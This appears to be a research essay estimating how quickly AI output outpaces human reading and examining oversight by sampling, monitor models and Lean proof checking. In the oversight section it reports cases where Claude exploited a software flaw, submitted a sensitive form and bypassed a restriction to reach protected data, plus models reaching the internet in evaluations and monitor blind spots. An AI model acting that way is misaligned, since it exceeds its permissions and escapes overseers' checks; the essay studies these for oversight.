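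At the tenfold annual growth that Thompson assumes, 55 trillion in mid-June would reach 176 trillion around mid-December 2026, six months later than projected. Thompson also expects a single company to pass the human total by January 2027. In May, Google's output was about a fifteenth of that total.

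## How fast is the readable fraction shrinking?

The fraction of AI output that people could read probably halves about every five months. At that rate, by early 2028 models will write more than all the world's literate adults could read full time, though the date could easily be up to a year earlier or later. Much of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate, which ranges in published series from threefold a year, in China's narrower count, to thirtyfold on OpenRouter.

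### From growth to halving time

Reading capacity hardly changes from one year to the next, so nearly all the change in the fraction comes from output. If output grows by a factor *G* each year and the fraction starts at *f*₀, then after *t* years it is:

$$f(t) = \frac{f_0}{G^t}$$

The fraction has halved when *G* to the power *t* equals 2. Taking logarithms gives the halving time in years:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln G}$$

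If AI output grows fourfold a year, the readable fraction halves every 6 months. Sevenfold growth shortens the halving time to 4.3 months, and tenfold growth to 3.6 months. Halving time depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so large disagreements about growth lead to fairly small disagreements about halving time. With sevenfold growth in output, a 1% annual rise in the number of readers would lengthen the halving time by less than a day.

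The series cover periods of different lengths, so each needs converting to a yearly rate. A total that rises from *A* to *B* in *m* months has:

$$G = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{12/m}$$

This conversion magnifies errors over short periods. If a three-month increase is 10% too high, the yearly rate comes out 46% too high.

### Google's growth slowed after mid-2025

Google has the longest series from a single company. In May 2026, Pichai gave three monthly token totals: 9.7 trillion two years earlier, roughly 480 trillion one year earlier, and over 3.2 quadrillion that month. Pichai (2025) gives two more totals from in between.

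| Period | Tokens a month | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 to 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| May to July 2025 | 480 to 980 trillion | 72-fold |
| July to October 2025 | 980 to 1,300 trillion | 3.1-fold |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 1,300 to 3,200 trillion | 4.7-fold |

Google rounds the last year's growth to sevenfold (it is closer to 6.7), but the total doubled in the first two months. Over the other ten months it grew at a rate of 4.1 times a year, which would halve the readable fraction about every six months instead of every four and a half.

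Tunguz (2025) noticed the slowdown in October 2025 and suggested several possible causes. Google might have been limiting free users to save money or running short of data centres. It might also have found ways to do the same work with fewer tokens, or the mix of internal and external use might have changed. Growth picked up a little afterwards but didn't return to its early 2025 rate.

Google's API traffic has grown at a similar pace. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion, according to quarterly figures that Rijo collected. At that rate, the readable fraction halves every 5.5 months. Growth was fastest in the first quarter of 2026, when traffic rose from 10 billion to more than 16 billion tokens a minute (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). This series is probably the cleanest, since one company publishes the same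 measure every quarter. But some of the growth may come from customers switching from competitors, which adds nothing to the world total.

### China's false jump

China's daily total rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Guancha puts that at a 1,400-fold rise in two years and two months, or 28-fold a year. Its chart also shows both June figures, 175 trillion from the narrower count and 500 trillion from the broader one.

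Connecting March's 140 trillion to June's 500 trillion is a mistake. It gives a 3.6-fold rise in three months, or 163-fold a year, which would mean the readable fraction was halving every seven weeks. News readers could make this mistake without seeing the chart, because TechNode reported the 140 trillion figure in July and JRJ reported the 500 trillion figure in October.

Within each series, growth is much slower. The narrower one rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 175 trillion in June, a rate of 3.1-fold a year. According to JRJ, the broader one nearly quadrupled over the same six months, a rate of just under 16-fold a year. The true rate is probably closer to threefold, because CAICT may have widened its count between the two dates. ByteDance's own total rose from 120 trillion in early spring to 180 trillion in June, or about fivefold a year.

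A mismatch of this kind affects the growth estimate less over a long period. From early 2024 to June 2026, growth was 22-fold a year if the series ends at 175 trillion and 34-fold if it ends at 500 trillion. Both rates are far higher than any in the narrower series since December, so they are a poor guide to future growth.

### OpenRouter grows faster than the world

OpenRouter's traffic has grown faster than any other series. It passed 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November 2026, or 30 trillion a day. Traffic therefore grew thirtyfold in a year, up from the 12.7-fold yearly increase that Dataconomy reported in early 2026, when the weekly total was about 12 trillion.

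A few models account for much of this. One version of DeepSeek processed 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026). That was nearly half the platform's total for the week before. A single popular model can therefore change the growth rate of the series.

Customers have also moved to cheaper models and used more tokens as a result. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the shift to Chinese open models since March nearly tripled OpenRouter's volume and cut its revenue per token by about 60%. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that paid token use rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending rose 7.6-fold, or about tenfold at a yearly rate.

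OpenRouter also handles only about a twentieth as many tokens as the central estimate for the world in mid-2026, so its volume can grow thirtyfold without the world total growing by a similar factor.

| Series | Period | Growth a year | Halving time if the output share is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, narrower | December 2025 to June 2026 | 3.1 | 7.4 months |
| Google, APIs | Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
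| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 | 4.4 months |
| China, broader | December 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 3 months |
| OpenRouter | November 2025 to November 2026 | 30 | 2.4 months |

Exponential View's world totals grow at a rate between those of Google and OpenRouter. Epoch AI puts their growth at around tenfold a year, and another account of the study puts it at 14-fold. A range of 4- to 10-fold a year for processed tokens excludes the two fastest series, for the reasons above. The lower end isn't based on China's narrower count because that count seems too incomplete.

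### Output grows more slowly than processed tokens

The figures so far count processed tokens, but the readable fraction depends on output tokens. Output's share of processed tokens has been falling, so output has grown more slowly than the total.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew fourfold, while the average reply grew 2.7-fold. The number of tokens processed per request therefore rose 3.9-fold, and the output share fell by nearly a third, or roughly 20% a year. Exponential View's totals imply about the same rate.

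The fall may have become steeper since then. Accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic made up 76% of its token volume in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). If output is 0.5% of agents' tokens and 11% of everyone else's, this shift would cut the overall output share from about 10% to 3%. Thirtyfold growth in processed tokens would then mean only ninefold growth in output.

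Reasoning has the opposite effect, because a model that reasons before answering writes much more for the same prompt. Aigazine gives the split for one day's use of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast on OpenRouter in November 2025: 206 billion prompt tokens, 33.3 billion reasoning tokens and 13.6 billion tokens of other output. Reasoning more than tripled the model's output and raised output's share of all tokens from 6% to nearly 19%.

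Reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost zero at the start of 2025 to around 60% near the end of the year, as Kindig notes. The average reply of 400 tokens already includes their reasoning, so longer prompts more than offset the effect of reasoning on output's share of all tokens. Reasoning also has less room to raise that share from here, because once most models reason, output per request rises only if they reason for longer.

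If output's share of processed tokens keeps falling by 20% a year, and processed tokens grow 4 to 10 times a year, output grows 3.2 to 8 times a year. At fivefold growth, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, the readable fraction halves every 5.2 months. Across the whole range, it halves every 4 to 7 months.

Text that models address to people is growing more slowly still. OpenAI's user numbers roughly doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If messages and replies per user stayed the same, the fraction of this text that any group could read would halve each year. Daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in a year, but from a smaller base. If the 5 trillion tokens a day that models address to people doubled every year, they would not exceed what literate adults could read full-time until late 2033.

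### Can the growth continue?

Producing more AI output requires more chips, more efficient models or both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch's rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. Calculation speed limits capacity growth in the long run because it grows 3.4-fold a year, more slowly than memory speed, which grows 4.1-fold.

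Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in the comparison. Nobody knows whether small or large models account for most of the growth in tokens, and price changes affect demand. More efficient software also lets small models replace large ones, so token counts can grow faster than the hardware. Epoch AI's tenfold figure for Google is also too high, since Google's own totals rose 6.7-fold.

In theory, the shortage should still be years away. At Epoch AI's 8:1 ratio, Exponential View's world total includes about 0.56 billion output tokens a second. Epoch AI's highest estimate of what Nvidia's newest chips could generate is 36 times that. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up with capacity in just over three years.

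In practice, companies are already short of capacity. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", and TechNode reported the same month that the maker of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had to suspend new consumer subscriptions days after launching it. This is probably partly because many of the chips train models, or run larger ones than Epoch AI assumed.

Prices give mixed evidence of a shortage. The average price of Chinese model services rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after a two-year price war, according to JRJ's summary of the CAICT report. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by 83% between January and November. The average price paid can fall even as individual models become more expensive, if buyers switch to cheaper ones.

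Price cuts may now increase token use less than they once did. EconoTimes reports that the price elasticity (how strongly use responds to price) for OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of 1, use rises just enough after a price cut to keep spending the same.

If a chip shortage limited output growth to 3.4-fold a year, the readable fraction would halve every 6.8 months, which is less than two months longer than with fivefold growth.

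### Earlier forecasts were mostly too low

Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts far slower growth. It expects token use to multiply by 24 between 2026 and 2030, or 2.2-fold a year, so the readable fraction would halve every ten and a half months. Kindig reports that the bank forecasts 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, 47 quadrillion in 2028 and 120 quadrillion in 2030. Growth would slow from 2.9-fold a year before 2028 to 1.6-fold a year afterward.

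If Goldman is right about the 2030 total and output is still 10% of it, models will write about 395 trillion tokens a day. Literate adults could read that in a little under four hours each, so humanity's full-time reading capacity would still be twice AI output.

The forecast starts from a level that was already too low, though, and similar forecasts have been far too low. The computer maker Dell first expected 1 quadrillion tokens a year by 2028 and had raised that to 57 quadrillion by October 2025. Its chief operating officer said at the time that he was sure the new number was wrong too. The central estimate for mid-2026 is 550 trillion tokens a day, or about 200 quadrillion a year, which is already 3.5 times Dell's revised forecast for 2028.

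The consultancy Tirias Research made a similar mistake. In 2023 it predicted 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024, and it later put the actual number at 667 trillion. Its newer forecast is 76.9 quadrillion a year by 2030. Kindig considers that already surpassed, but describes the Tirias figures as both "output" and "usage". If they cover only output, the 2026 level is about 20 quadrillion, still below the forecast.

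Some forecasts have been too high, probably including Thompson's prediction that AI output would exceed human speech and writing in June 2026. Past underestimates are a reason to doubt Goldman's forecast of 2.2-fold growth, but they don't show that tenfold growth will last.

### When output passes what everyone could read

The same logarithms give the date when AI output will exceed a group's reading capacity. If capacity is *C* tokens a day and output is now *O*, the time until they are equal is:

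$$t = \frac{\ln (C/O)}{\ln G}$$

For all literate adults reading eight hours a day, *C* is 820 trillion and *O* was 55 trillion in mid-2026, so capacity was 15 times output. With fivefold growth:

$$t = \frac{\ln (820/55)}{\ln 5} = \frac{2.70}{1.61} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

The table counts from 1 July 2026. It also shows the date for adults who read only an hour a day, whose combined capacity is 103 trillion tokens.

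| Output growth a year | Halving time | Passes eight hours' reading | Passes one hour's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 10.5 months | December 2029 | April 2027 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | December 2028 | January 2027 |
| 4 | 6 months | June 2028 | December 2026 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | March 2028 | November 2026 |
| 7 | 4.3 months | November 2027 | October 2026 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2026 |

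If output has grown at least fivefold a year since the summer, literate adults could no longer read all of it in an hour a day. Output had already passed software developers' reading capacity by then, so the formula gives a negative time for them. At sevenfold growth, developers could last have read everything in early 2025.

An error in the amount of output affects the date much less than it affects the fraction. If models really write three times as much as the central estimate, every uncapped fraction is three times smaller. But output growing fivefold a year triples in about eight months anyway, so the date when it passes human capacity moves forward by only those eight months. In general, an error by a factor *K* shifts the date by:

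$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln G}$$

The combined error of 3.1 in the fraction therefore moves the March 2028 date by eight and a half months in either direction. Faster growth reduces this shift, to six months if output grows tenfold a year. Even the choice of readers has a limited effect. Developers have 1/180 of the reading capacity of all literate adults, yet at sevenfold growth output passed their capacity only 2.7 years before it will pass everyone's.

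Errors in the growth rate shift the date about as much as errors in the level. Output growth of 8 would bring the date forward to October 2027, and growth of 3.2 would delay it to October 2028. If the two kinds of error are independent, the plausible range is about May 2027 to February 2029.

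## Does it matter for oversight that most AI output goes unread?

Unread output matters most when an error or a harmful action would show up only there and nobody has another way to catch it. People can oversee AI systems with much less reading by sampling the output, having other models read it, or running a program that checks the result, but a person still has to examine something.

### Nobody vouches for text that nobody has read

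Human writing nearly always has at least one reader, its author. For most of history, writing took more effort than reading, so any text was evidence that a person had spent time on it. The software engineer Martsinovich calls this evidence "proof-of-thought" in *It's rude to show AI output to people*. A model can write a long report in seconds, and its user can pass it on unread. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) makes the related argument that AI can make cooperation harder by making thinking easier.

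The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something stake some of their reputation on it. Others can question them, trace the claim to its source, and trust them less if it turns out to be wrong. The essay describes a model's sentence, by contrast, as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". This objection applies even if models have minds, because the text still isn't the testimony of the person who shares it.

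Courts already require attorneys to read and verify the citations they file. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined an attorney $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* for filings that contained 21 fake quotations. According to the Daily Journal, the court ruled that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". The University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* says that anyone who publishes AI text should do the same, and that a glance is not enough.

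These arguments concern text that one person presents to another, which is about a tenth of what models write. The worry for oversight is broader, because problems in any text can go unnoticed if nobody reads it. Programmers have long relied on reading each other's code as a last safeguard. The investment firm Heavybit's *Write-Only Code* considers what could replace that safeguard once companies ship code that no person reads.

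Unread text isn't always dangerous. For decades, compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip, have produced code that almost nobody reads. Programmers trust compilers because they follow fixed rules and because millions of people would notice if they often went wrong. Language models don't follow fixed rules in that sense, so people need other grounds for trusting their unread output.

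### Much of the output needs no reader

Users seldom need to read an agent's intermediate steps, but some harmful actions appear only there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach protected data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. But if a user had asked for a table of the protected data, someone who read only the table would not learn how the agent got the data, even if every row was accurate.

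People can find such actions without reading everything. Agents act mainly through tool calls, and software can list the calls that send data, spend money or delete files. The average Copilot session had 43.6 tool calls, so a person could look through the full list in minutes. But some calls make sense only with the text around them, and a program that an agent writes can do harm when someone runs it later.

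### A random sample can stand for the whole

Reviewers can estimate how often a model goes wrong without reading more than a tiny part of its output. Suppose a share *p* of all outputs is bad. A randomly chosen output is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* turn out to be good, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which so clean a sample would have had only a 5% chance:

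$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula. With 300 clean samples, the limit is 1% whether the model wrote a million replies or a trillion. This kind of check therefore doesn't get weaker as the share of output that people can read shrinks.

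The table assumes replies of 300 tokens and a reviewer who checks 12,000 tokens a day.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on the bad share | Bad outputs still possible in a billion | Working days to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 750 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 75,000 |

A team of 15 could check 30,000 replies in ten weeks. Even if all of them were good, a billion replies could still include up to 100,000 bad ones. That may be acceptable for clumsy translations but not for commands that delete a customer's records. To be 95% confident that a billion outputs contain no bad ones, reviewers would have to check 950 million of them, because they would find a single bad output only if it were among those they read.

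Important cases can be so rare that a random sample of AI output would probably miss them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, or records of its models' work, to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Reading every transcript at ten minutes each would have taken people ten million working days. If the incidents took up 1,000 of the transcripts, a random sample of 30,000 would have had a 6% chance of including even one. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so sampling each partner's work separately would have improved the odds.

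The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every bad output they read. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. An agent's harmful plan may look harmless in any single step, so reviewers need to sample whole sessions. At the Copilot averages, a session contains roughly 25,000 output tokens. Checking 30,000 sessions would take more than 60,000 working days, over 80 times as long as checking 30,000 chat replies.

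### Other models can read for people

If models condensed all AI output to a hundredth of its length, the 55 trillion tokens a day would shrink to 550 billion:

$$\frac{55 \text{ trillion}}{100} = 550 \text{ billion} \qquad \frac{550 \text{ billion}}{152{,}000} \approx 3.6 \text{ million reader-days}$$

The world's software developers could read the summaries in just under an hour a day each. The summarizing models would have to take all 55 trillion tokens as input, which would add about 10% to the volume AI systems process. If output grows fivefold a year, it grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, so by about May 2029 the summaries would be as long as the full output was in mid-2026.

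Even a hundredth of the output would be far too much for the 2,000 people who work on AI safety to read. They would need it condensed by a factor of about 180,000, which leaves less than one token for the amount of text one person can read in a day. No summary can be that short, so a model would have to select a few items to show them and drop the rest.

People now have to trust the model that reads for them. A summary one-hundredth the length of the original leaves out nearly all the detail, and its readers can't tell whether the missing part mattered. A model that overlooked a dangerous command would write the same reassuring summary as one that had nothing to report. Models can also repeat each other's mistakes. The Daily Journal reported that the AI tools in the *Noland* case amplified each other's fabrications.

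AI labs use models to pick out suspicious cases. Over five months, a model screened tens of millions of OpenAI's internal agent runs and passed about 1,000 conversations to people, according to IT Brief Australia.

Screening finds rare events much better than random sampling does. If 1,000 of a billion outputs are bad, a monitor that catches 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would catch 990 and miss ten, whereas a random sample of 30,000 would probably contain none. But the monitor would also raise about a million false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person more than 10,000 working days.

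The 99% figure needs its own evidence. Testers can plant known bad outputs and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags all of 300 randomly chosen test cases, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for cases of that kind. Real failures may differ from invented ones, so people also need to read some of the output the monitor didn't flag.

### A machine check can replace reading

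In November 2026, mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for any of them to read. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude to prove it. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines.

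At ten tokens a line, as for ordinary code, the proof's roughly 17.4 million lines come to about 174 million tokens, or 1,143 days of reading for one person at prose speed. That is nearly five years at 240 working days a year, and twice that if the lines average 20 tokens. Checking the proof at 800 lines a day would take 90 years on the same schedule.

Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody had to read every line to check the proof, because a small program called the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

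People still had to read the statement that the code proves, to be sure that it was the Riemann hypothesis. The two-line statement says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of the input is ½. (It also excludes the input 1, where the function needs special treatment.) It depends on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which experts had vetted. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of the proof matters in principle.

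A valid proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should say that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version also allows zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. About 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

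Some statements are also long. In the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the essential definitions fill about 5,600 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 28 hours to check them. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

People have to trust the checker too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Programmers responded by writing more independent checkers, including some, such as con-leche, that come with a proof of their own correctness. A model that summarizes text is much harder to verify this way, because nobody can state exactly what a good summary must contain.

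A checker can also make a shorter version of a proof trustworthy. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines five days after the original release. This version is nearly 230 times shorter, and readers don't need to trust whoever shortened it because the checkers accepted it too. But a certified proof may explain little. Mathematicians were still struggling to understand the argument a week after the first release, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

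Most AI output cannot be checked automatically, because nobody can write down exactly what would make it correct. No program can determine whether a meeting summary is fair, whether medical advice suits a patient, or whether an agent's account of its own work leaves out something important.

Software falls in between. Langley recalls that the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote over 20 times as many lines of proof as of program code. Models can now do much of the proof writing, but someone still has to specify what the program should do. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a standard web application that the programmer could only partly prove correct, even though it was written entirely in Lean.

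Tests take less work than proofs. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Phillip Mortimer argued that people can't review AI-written code at scale, so tests should define what the code does and automated reviews should replace human ones. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and if an agent writes the tests, a person needs to read them. An agent can also do something unauthorized while writing a program that passes every test.

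### Choosing a measure

The readable fraction helps decide whether a rule that people must read everything is practical. An attorney can read every citation in a brief, but a company whose employees each generate 80,000 output tokens of code a day would need about ten reviewers per employee to check it all. Because the readable fraction halves about every five months, a team that can just keep up with its agents today would soon have to give up such a rule.

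The fraction can't show whether an agent is safe enough to have access to payments or live servers, because it gives every token the same weight. For that decision, a better measure is the share of consequential actions that a person has examined:

$$e = \frac{\text{consequential actions that a person examined}}{\text{all consequential actions}}$$

Suppose an agent writes two million tokens over 10,000 steps, and 20 of those steps move money or change a live system. A reviewer who examines 18 of the 20, with 1,000 tokens of context each, reads less than 1% of the text but checks 90% of the consequential actions. Someone could read half of the text and still miss all 20. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee agents' actions.

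A laboratory could raise its score by defining "consequential" narrowly. Outside reviewers could test the definition by sampling the actions that the laboratory labelled routine, though by the 3/*n* rule the sample could again miss rare mistakes. They would also need to know how long people spent on each action, since someone who approves an action every few seconds has hardly examined it.
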